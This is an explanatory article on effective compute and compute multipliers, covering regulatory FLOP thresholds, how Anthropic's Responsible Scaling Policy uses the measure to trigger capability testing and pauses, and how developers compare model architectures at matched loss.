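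Similar disagreements arose in late 2026 over a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the threshold could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He said it was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs associated with leading models. This objection is good if the law is meant to cover only the frontier, but weaker if it is meant to cover every model above a certain capability, because the compute needed to reach that capability keeps falling.

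### Objections to compute thresholds in general

Updating the threshold would not satisfy critics who doubt that compute is a good guide to risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She noted that neither the US nor the EU had justified its threshold (10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOPs, respectively), and that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. The rules also left out important details of how to count FLOPs, which created loopholes, and ignored computation used to improve answers after training.

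Hooker gave examples of small models outperforming large ones, such as Aya 23 8B easily beating BLOOM 176B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against counting FLOPs than it appears, because an 8B model trained on 22 times as much text as BLOOM would use about as much compute. Her argument that better data and training methods can replace compute does not depend on such comparisons, and effective compute was designed to address the problem it raises.

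She proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures. The automatic threshold would avoid long delays in updating the law, but it would move with the frontier, so the law could stop covering a model of a given capability as newer ones overtook it.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to find the few models worth examining, and then to choose safeguards based on tests of what those models can do. A first filter can be crude because closer tests follow, so Hooker's objections are much stronger against a rule that imposes expensive safeguards based on compute alone. But even a first filter fails if it misses dangerous models, and changes in training have made that more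 likely.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind described these changes. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since relied more on reasoning training, a form of post-training that uses reinforcement learning to improve problem-solving. OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If so, the legal count would have risen by less than 10%. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, which does not count as training.

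Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much. That reason weakened as reasoning training expanded. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months. The EU and California already count such training, but they weight every operation equally, even if operations spent on reasoning raise capabilities far more than others.

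Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", makes it unclear which operations to count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the training compute. If a regulator counts only the student's training, a developer could make a capable model that appears to have used very little compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by requiring developers to include the FLOPs used to create the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Other compute is still easy to miss, such as that used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

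Effective compute could avoid some of these accounting problems because it depends on the finished model's performance, not on which operations are counted. A reasoning test, unlike pretraining loss, would reflect o1's improvement. Effective compute would also reflect what a distilled model had learned from its teacher.

Neither measure normally covers tools added after training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which makes the underlying model much more capable by connecting it to tools and databases. This takes no additional training compute, and effective compute would reflect the improvement only if the model were tested with the same tools.

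Epoch AI still saw advantages in counting compute, because developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to be among those that use the most. Epoch AI suggested combining the count with direct tests of capabilities, and regulating particular uses of AI or whole organisations as well as individual models. California may move further towards direct testing. In November 2026, its Governor announced proposals for mandatory independent safety tests throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

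## October 2024 to 2025: Anthropic redefines the measure and applies it to the speed of AI progress

While lawmakers settled on counting actual FLOPs, Anthropic kept effective compute for its internal rules. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, defined the measure more exactly. In the same version, Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety buffer and began using effective compute to judge whether AI progress had become dangerously fast.

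Anthropic also changed some of the terms. An AI safety level (ASL) now meant only a set of safeguards, where before it had also meant a class of models. A "capability threshold" is the level of a dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

### An increase by a factor of K

Under the new definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science.

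This resolves part of Larsen's complaint. The first version gave loss on a test set only as an example, whereas the new datasets are at least related to the risks. The baseline is also more concrete, because Anthropic now asks how far it would have to scale up a particular model instead of imagining training without an unlisted set of newer techniques. Because the definition covers only increases, the company never has to state a model's total effective compute.

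Anthropic did not publish the weights, and whether a test is due can depend on them. Suppose a new model's gain in coding is equivalent to scaling up the baseline eightfold, and its gain in science to scaling it up twofold. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 4, which is enough to require a test. If science counts twice as much as coding, the mean is about 3.2, and no test is due.

Anthropic also did not name the baseline model, the scale of the comparison, or how it would scale the baseline up. If the baseline is a small model already trained on a lot of text, training it on more text will improve it only slowly, so a given improvement will correspond to a large K. Adding parameters as well would make the baseline improve faster and K smaller. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar measure.

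### How the policy used effective compute

Under version 2.0, Anthropic tests models in two stages. A preliminary assessment checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. This is the case if its effective compute has risen at least fourfold on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. A model that meets either condition gets a comprehensive assessment, and the official in charge of the policy can also order one at any time. Other models need no further testing.

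Counting from the last comprehensive assessment prevents a problem that came up in the discussion of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company can run a few voluntary tests on an intermediate model without restarting the count, so two successive twofold improvements still amount to a fourfold one.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold, or else act as though the model has passed it. Anthropic has to identify the most likely ways someone could misuse the model, show by testing that the model lacks the skills needed for that misuse, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring those skills out. It also forecasts informally how the results might change before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of the model reaching the trigger.

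Effective compute also determines when Anthropic has to pause training. If one of its models requires the ASL-3 security standard, which protects the weights against theft by most non-state attackers, Anthropic cannot train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities" until it meets that standard. The phrase is defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. Anthropic compares the two models during pretraining and pauses if the new one reaches that level.

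A limit of 1x leaves no room for measurement error. On the invented reference curve from the earlier examples, if the measured loss were 1% too high, the new model would have about 1.3 times the other model's effective compute before the company noticed that it had caught up. The comparison also covers only pretraining, so a model that stopped at 0.9x could still become more dangerous than the other through better fine-tuning.

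Anthropic used calendar time for post-training enhancements because it had no metric for their effect. Davidson and colleagues had converted the effects of such enhancements into compute, but their results varied too much between benchmarks to serve as a metric. Anthropic was still researching how to include these enhancements in one overall measure.

Because the two triggers work separately, a model can stay just below both and still improve a lot. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic estimates that post-training enhancements give a gain of about 3-fold a year, or 1.7-fold in six months. A model with a 3.9-fold gain from pretraining and almost six months of these enhancements would gain nearly 6.8-fold in total. Under the first version's three-month limit, it could have gained at most about 5.1-fold.

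### The end of the sixfold buffer

A combined gain of 6.8 would have exceeded the old 6x buffer, but Anthropic said it dropped the buffer because it could not measure it. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

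That is a reasonable defence of the tests already done, but a weaker defence of the method. A buffer is easiest to estimate when abilities improve smoothly, so if the company could not establish one then, it would be even less likely to do so for an ability that appeared suddenly.

The review also reported that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, leaving out step-by-step prompting could understate a model's abilities by more than the whole buffer on some tasks. Anthropic believed the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

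Anthropic extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It replaced the buffer with general requirements to match the effort potential attackers would make and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic wrote that it still aspired to a precise buffer, but that the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions.

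Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval between tests but dropped the 6x buffer. In the first version, that buffer had left a theoretical margin of at least 1.5x at the next test. Under version 2.0, the company has to judge each time whether the next fourfold rise is safe. If a model is only just below a threshold, the official in charge may limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards are ready. This flexibility fits the evidence better than the unmeasured 6x buffer did, but it gives outsiders even less to check.

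### From testing interval to speed limit

Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, since these could advance AI too quickly for the company to assess the risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic defines this acceleration by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. The threshold is a rise in one year, observed or projected, equal to two years of average progress between early 2018 and early 2024. To put a number on it, the company multiplied three yearly growth rates:

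- **Training compute of leading models:** 4.2x, an estimate from Epoch AI.
- **Efficiency of language models:** 2.8x, which corresponds to the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues.
- **Post-training enhancements:** 3x, Anthropic's own informal estimate.

The product is about 35x a year. Two years of growth at that rate give 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000x. This rounding makes the threshold slightly easier to reach, since 1,000-fold growth takes about 23 months at 35x a year.

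Squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in the three factors. If post-training enhancements are worth 2x a year instead of 3x, two years of progress come to only about 550x. The efficiency factor is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' conference paper implies 3.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1x to 12.4x. The table keeps growth in training compute at 4.2x and varies the other two:

| Efficiency per year | Post-training per year | Total per year | Total in two years | Years of past progress in 1,000x |
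|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x | 3x | 35x | 1,200x | 1.9 |
| 2.8x | 2x | 24x | 550x | 2.2 |
| 2.8x | 4x | 47x | 2,200x | 1.8 |
| 2.1x | 3x | 26x | 700x | 2.1 |
| 3.9x | 3x | 49x | 2,400x | 1.8 |
| 12.4x | 3x | 156x | 24,000x | 1.4 |

The two-year totals differ by a factor of more than 40, but the last column varies much less. Because growth compounds, a large error in the multiple produces only a modest error in the years of progress it represents. If the right post-training factor is 2, a threshold of 1,000x requires 2.2 years of progress at the past rate in a single year, close to the intended two. The threshold is therefore a tolerable guide to whether progress has roughly doubled in speed, even though 1,000x is a poor measure of how much better a model has become.

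### Whether the three factors can be multiplied

Anthropic uses "effective compute" in two senses in the same policy. For the fourfold trigger, it covers only pretraining, because the company had no metric for the effect of post-training. For the speed threshold, it also includes post-training, which contributes a factor of 3 every year. Without that factor, average growth would be about 12x a year and the threshold about 140x. A company that measured only pretraining progress but compared it with 1,000x would be using a threshold about seven times too high.

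The factors also come from different kinds of evidence. The first comes from counting operations in the largest training runs, the second comes from the loss of models of many sizes, and Anthropic names no test for the third. As with Hernandez and Brown's 7.5-million-fold estimate, multiplying the factors is valid only if the gains are about the same for the largest models and on the tasks that matter.

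The product may also count some gains twice. Ho and colleagues could not fully separate better methods from larger scale, so if part of the 2.8x came from scale, that part is counted twice. Gains from pretraining and post-training may overlap as well. A model that has already learned from its training text to work through problems step by step probably gains less from a prompt that asks it to.

Anthropic does not name the baseline for the speed threshold. If effective compute grew by an average of 35x a year for six years, it rose about two-billion-fold in total. Growth in actual compute accounts for a factor of only about 5,500, which leaves a factor of about 350,000 for better methods. Scaling up a 2018 design to check that figure would be too expensive for anyone.

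The choice of reference matters a great deal even over a single year. On the invented curve, a 1,000-fold rise lowers the loss from 2.70 to 2.20. The same improvement would count as about 2,200x if the reference model's exponent were 0.09 instead of 0.1, and about 530x if it were 0.11. Much of this error would cancel out if Anthropic measured recent and past progress with the same method and reference. But the 35x comes from multiplying published averages, and Anthropic does not explain how it would measure recent progress.

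A fast year would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because companies might have bought far more chips. If training compute kept growing at 4.2x a year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 240, compared with the usual 8.4. That is about 2.6 years of progress in methods in one year, so AI would have to more than double the pace of that progress. Anthropic clarified in 2026 that it meant the pace of overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The most capable model might also belong to a competitor, in which case Anthropic would have to estimate the model's training compute from outside.

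### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

In version 2.0, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for a model that met either part of the research threshold, and expected to require more security if progress accelerated dramatically. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, separated the two parts. Automating an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, which still required ASL-3 security, along with a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic expected to require a written argument for that level too. The 35x estimate and the 1,000x threshold did not change.

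Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which followed on 14 May, kept them the same, along with the definition of effective compute and the 4x and 1x rules. It changed only which of Anthropic's own staff the company had to guard against under ASL-3 security.

The speed calculation had little practical effect at first. In all three versions, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds with a simpler test, which checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It had to test for the thresholds themselves only once a model passed.

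### The trigger in 2025

The fourfold trigger, by contrast, affected how thoroughly Anthropic tested new models. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a comprehensive assessment. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025), this included trials of how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks, attempts by outside experts to draw out harmful abilities, and assessments by third parties. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

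Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company reports that the new model met neither the fourfold nor the six-month criterion relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require new tests. As thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, noted, the whole testing process was therefore optional. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but held no trials with people and arranged no new pre-release tests by its government partners. Some of the results were:

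| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology, score out of 1 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Average best speed-up of language-model training code | 2.99x | 2.84x |
| Best speed-up of a low-level program for AI chips | 73x | 58x |

Anthropic does not give a figure for the rise in effective compute for Opus 4.1, just as it gave none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier. But the changes in these scores are small and mixed, so it is plausible that Opus 4.1 was well short of the trigger.

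The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less clear. Anthropic reports in the model's *System Card* (2025), published in September, that it too fell short of "notably more capable", even though it outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests. The company describes the improvements in reasoning and mathematics as substantial, and those in cybersecurity as meaningful, particularly in finding vulnerabilities. It again explains the release decision without giving an effective-compute figure. Sonnet models are generally smaller than Opus models, so much of the gain may have come from post-training, which the fourfold trigger did not cover.

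The calendar trigger did not apply either, because only about four months had passed since the assessment of Opus 4. The three-month rule in the first version would have required a test. Anthropic chose to run extensive automated tests for both ASL-3 and ASL-4 risks, found the model well below the ASL-4 thresholds, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards.

By February 2026, with version 2.2 still in force, Anthropic was making such decisions by comparing models' test scores directly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model scored no higher than the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 on automated tests of dangerous abilities, and so received the same ASL-3 safeguards.

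## 2025 and 2026: comparing architectures at the same scale

Anthropic moved towards comparing test scores directly, but developers still routinely used compute multipliers for a narrower purpose. They used them to estimate how much compute a change to one part of an architecture would save at the scale they planned to train. Effective compute is best suited to this question because the reference is the developer's own current design, which it can still train, tune and test alongside the new one. The two designs also usually perform similarly, so the developer rarely has to extrapolate the reference's curve far beyond its existing runs.

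### The matched comparison

The architecture should be the only difference between the two sets of models. The developer therefore takes these steps:

1. Use the same training data, tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), passage length and test text for both designs.
2. Tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each design.
3. Train both designs at several sizes, and score each run only after it has finished.
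4. Fit a curve to each design's losses, pick a loss that both curves reach near the planned scale, and divide the reference's compute at that loss by the new design's.

The multiplier for the design in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* grows with passage length. The design performs fewer attention operations than a standard mixture-of-experts model, and attention takes up more of the computation in longer passages.

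The second step takes a lot of compute. *ArchSpace* offers three levels of effort for its five compute budgets. The lowest reuses the reference model's best settings and trains one new model per budget, for five runs. The next trains four to six model sizes at each budget, for 20 to 30 runs. The highest also searches for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments) at every model size. With the suggested grid of 16 combinations, this takes 320 to 480 runs. Reusing settings is reasonable for a small change, but it favours the reference model if the new design works best with different settings.

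Runs have to finish before their losses are compared, because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss by different amounts in different runs. When *ArchSpace* trained models with a billion parameters, the runs with lower learning rates had lower losses until this final stage, but a run with a higher rate ended with the lowest loss.

Training at only a few sizes can also inflate the multiplier if the developer joins the results with straight lines. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how transformers represent each token's position, explains that a straight line between two runs lies above the real curve, so the reference seems to need more compute than it does. On the invented reference curve from the earlier examples, runs with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs have losses of about 2.70 and 2.50. A straight line between them reaches a loss of 2.573 at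 about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but the curve reaches it at 4 × 10²⁴. Drawing the line against the logarithm of compute, as *LeRoPE* does, gives 4.2 × 10²⁴.

### The same loss or the same compute

A developer could instead train both designs with the same compute and compare their losses. This shows which design is better but not how much compute it saves, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

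Comparing losses can also make a steady advantage look as if it is fading. On the invented reference curve, a design that beats the reference by 0.05 at 10²¹ FLOPs has a multiplier of about 1.3. If its lead shrinks to 0.025 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, the multiplier is still about 1.3, because the curve is flatter there and the same reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

Another advantage of comparing compute at one loss is that the ratios chain exactly. Let C_A, C_B and C_C be the compute that designs A, B and C need to reach the same loss. Then

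(C_A/C_B) × (C_B/C_C) = C_A/C_C

because C_B cancels. A company that has measured B against A and C against B can therefore work out how much C saves compared with A, without training A again. Suppose the three designs need the following amounts of compute, in units of 10²³ FLOPs:

| Loss | A | B | C | A/B | B/C | A/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.57 | 48 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

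In each row, A/B times B/C equals A/C. But if the company measures B against A at a loss of 2.70, and later measures C against B at 2.57, it gets 2 × 2 = 4, which is wrong at both losses because the compute B needs for one loss does not cancel the compute it needs for the other. This can happen even if every test uses the same budget, since a better design reaches a lower loss on that budget. The product is correct if the multipliers are the same at every loss. Otherwise the company needs the ratio of compute between the two designs' curves at a stated loss, which is how Chen and colleagues define the multiplier.

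Chaining works for complete designs, but not for separate changes to one design. If two changes each give a multiplier of 1.2 alone, a model with both may fall short of 1.44, because the changes may correct the same weakness. Measurement errors can also build up along a chain. If a company measures ten improvements in turn and overestimates each by 3%, the combined multiplier is 34% too high.

### Mixture-of-experts models against dense ones

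In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some parts of the network with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute this saves. Its "efficiency leverage" is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss, which is the same quantity as the compute multiplier.

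The researchers, from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first looked for the best settings for each type of model. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models did best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates. They also did best when they were smaller and trained on more text. The team then varied one feature of the experts at a time, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The share of experts that each token uses mattered most, and a smaller share saved more compute. The team assumed that the features' effects were largely independent and acknowledged that it might have missed interactions.

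From these results the team derived a formula for the leverage. It predicted a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs for a design in which each token uses about 3% of the experts. To check this, the team trained a model of this kind, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model on the same text:

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters (used for each token) | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
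| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Average benchmark score | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 51.8 | 35.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 35.7 | 48.0 |

Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute is roughly the ratio of their active parameters, or 7.1. Their final losses differed by only about 0.01, which supports the prediction of a leverage around 7. It is less clear that the leverage is above 7, because Tian and colleagues write in one place that Ling-mini-beta had the lower loss and in another that it nearly matched the dense model. On the invented reference curve, a difference of 0.01 near a loss of 2.57 corresponds to about 12% of the compute, so the leverage could be anywhere from 6.4 to 8.

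The dense model also trained on about 164 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla study's 20. A larger dense model trained on less text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute, and the same is true of Ling-mini-beta. The sevenfold figure therefore compares two models that are small for their training budgets, not the least compute each design needs to reach that loss. It is also an average over tasks, and the dense model scored 12 points higher on BBH.

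The Ling team used a similar design for its Ling 2.0 models. Its technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), describes a "wind tunnel" of five standard training runs for judging any proposed change. The models range from 500 million to 8 billion parameters, and their settings come from fitted scaling laws. Together the five runs use 35% as much compute as the team's traditional test, a single model trained on 400 billion tokens, and they show how a change's benefit varies with scale. The team also reports sevenfold leverage for the finished models, meaning that they perform as well as dense models with about seven times as many active parameters. This comparison is weaker evidence than the matched pair, because models from different developers differ in more than their architecture.

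### Microsoft AI's efficiency gain

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a similar method. Its "efficiency gain" is the compute multiplier, except that the company can measure it in training time as well as in FLOPs.

The reference is a "ladder" of models of increasing size. The number of layers determines the rest of each model's shape, and all the models in an experiment train on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The company builds each change it accepts into the next ladder, so each gain is relative to a recent design, and the company can multiply successive gains only if the conditions for chaining are met.

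Microsoft AI measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, all with the same tokenizer. Coding makes up half of the combined score, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. The company prefers loss to benchmark scores for these experiments partly because small models can fail a benchmark for irrelevant reasons. For example, a model may know a fact but not yet have learned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

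Microsoft AI usually measures training compute in FLOPs. Engineers have often spent years making established designs run fast, so a new design may take longer to train because nobody has optimized it. Counting operations shows how the designs might compare if both were equally optimized. But training time also matters when a company has a limited number of chips, so Microsoft AI calculates some gains using training time on its existing hardware and software.

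The two measures can disagree about which design is better. MAI-Thinking-1 alternates mixture-of-experts layers with dense ones. Microsoft AI compared this layout with the more common one, which has experts in every layer, using models with 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. With the alternating layout as the reference, the gains were:

| Design | Gain in FLOPs | Gain in time |
|---|---|---|
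| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, including one that all tokens use | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The design with a shared expert has a compute multiplier of 1.03, so it is slightly better than the reference when measured in FLOPs. It is clearly worse when measured in time, since the reference would match its loss in 82% of the time. Dividing 0.82 by 1.03 gives 0.80, so the new design performed about 20% fewer operations per hour. A likely reason is that sending tokens to experts on other chips takes time but hardly any arithmetic. In a training run of fixed length, the new design would have 18% less effective compute than the reference, even though each of its operations is worth 1.03 of the reference's. Microsoft AI kept the alternating layout.

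In another experiment, Microsoft AI increased the number of experts while each token still used eight. Compared with 256 experts, the overall gain in FLOPs was about 1.19 with 512 experts and 1.35 with 1,024, where it ranged from 1.13 to 1.41 depending on the subject. The company nevertheless chose 512, to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model.

Tian and colleagues counted only theoretical FLOPs and acknowledge that real training times can differ, so their sevenfold saving in operations may not be a sevenfold saving in time. Chen and colleagues found that the growing advantage of their designs over a standard transformer also held when they measured training time.

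### Weak references and unequal tuning

A poorly tuned reference makes almost any new method look good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed how large this effect can be for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. An optimizer is part of the training recipe, not the architecture, but the comparison works the same way. Researchers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but many had run AdamW with the settings published for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer could have shown a twofold gain over the old settings without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. When AdamW was well tuned, none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast,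 and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Giving both methods the same settings is unfair, because their best settings can differ. The optimizer Lion, for example, worked best with about six times as much weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) as AdamW did.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same optimizers on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, adjusting the settings for each size by rules they had derived. The advantage over AdamW stayed close to 1.4, but it quickly disappeared as the models grew when the settings were scaled incorrectly. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues found a smaller advantage in larger models, but the two results are not directly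 comparable because Wen's figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text per parameter.

Differences in data can have similar effects. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on a fixed amount of text and concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models faded beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues think the mixture-of-experts models in that study had too little text, because such models do best with more text than dense models do. Their own comparison used a trillion tokens, which was ample for both types.

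Training data can also contain the answers to the test. Microsoft AI found copies of nearly every public benchmark on GitHub, a website for sharing code, typically with solutions. In some of its experiments, adding data meant to improve coding also improved scores on obscure general knowledge. If two designs train on different data, a leak like this can make one look like the better architecture.

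### Why outsiders can rarely make the comparison

A company can control these things because it has the data, code and settings for both designs, and enough chips to train them again. An outsider comparing models from two companies usually faces differences in data, tokenizers and tuning all at once, and may not know how much compute either company used. Microsoft AI published its formula, the weight it gives each test and the sizes of its models, so an outsider can follow its calculation. But outsiders can't reproduce the results, because the test collections are private and Microsoft AI withholds the full list of its training datasets, partly for legal and competitive reasons.

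Outsiders could run their own experiments, but few have the compute to do so thoroughly. *ArchSpace* used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs to find good settings for a single billion-parameter design, which would take one A100 chip about 85 weeks at its full rated speed. A complete training run with those settings took less than a tenth as much compute. *ArchSpace* has published its tuned reference models and recipes so that other researchers can use their compute on the new design they want to test.

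Published references reduce the compute needed for the comparison, but very small gains remain hard to measure. The *ArchSpace* scaling laws predicted losses to within 0.5% for runs with up to ten times the largest compute budget used to fit them. By Kaplan and colleagues' conversion, a 0.5% error in loss corresponds to about 10% of the compute, more than three times the 3% gain in FLOPs that Microsoft AI measured for the layout with a shared expert.

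## 2025 and 2026: experiments on how the result depends on scale and reference model

A matched comparison gives a compute multiplier at one scale. Developers who apply it to a much larger model, or chain such multipliers across a decade, assume that it stays the same as compute grows. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this assumption by training old and new designs at several sizes. Moving from LSTMs to transformers saved a much larger share of compute in large models than in small ones. Most later changes to the transformer saved about the same share at every size tested, though there are exceptions.

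### Why the multiplier can grow with compute

Two designs that train and test on the same text should have the same floor, because the floor comes from the unpredictability of the text. They differ in their reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor. Suppose it is a × C^(−p) for the reference and b × C^(−q) for the new design, where C is training compute. If the reference trains with C FLOPs, the new design reaches the same loss with a different amount, C′:

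b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the multiplier:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. Otherwise it changes with compute without limit. With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the multiplier grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute makes it about four times larger. If it is 10 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the other values follow:

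| Reference's compute | New design's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.63 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 100 |

Below 10¹⁵ FLOPs the new design is worse than the reference, so a developer who tried it only in tiny models would reject it. The multipliers in the table also depend on which model's FLOPs are counted. At 10²³ FLOPs, the multiplier is 40 if those are the reference's FLOPs, but 100 if they are the new design's. When the multiplier is constant, this makes no difference.

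To distinguish these ideas, Gundlach and colleagues call f the compute-equivalent gain function and use "multiplier" only for its value at one amount of compute. The formula may also help explain why Erdil and Besiroglu measured faster progress in image recognition when they chose a higher accuracy target. If newer designs have steeper curves, their advantage is larger at the scales needed to reach a higher target.

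### Tests of single changes at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines whether restricting access to advanced chips would stop language models from improving. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute.

They first classified well-known advances using published results. They estimated the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, because transformers in the original translation experiments matched earlier systems with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the compute. They estimated a gain of 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models. The upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. This comparison is weak evidence about architecture because different companies trained the two models on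 different chips. They classified both advances as compute-dependent.

They then trained small copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the changed model needed:

| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
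|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation are shared) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic with less movement of data) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization (rescaling values inside the network) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding each token's position) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
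| The three independent changes together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

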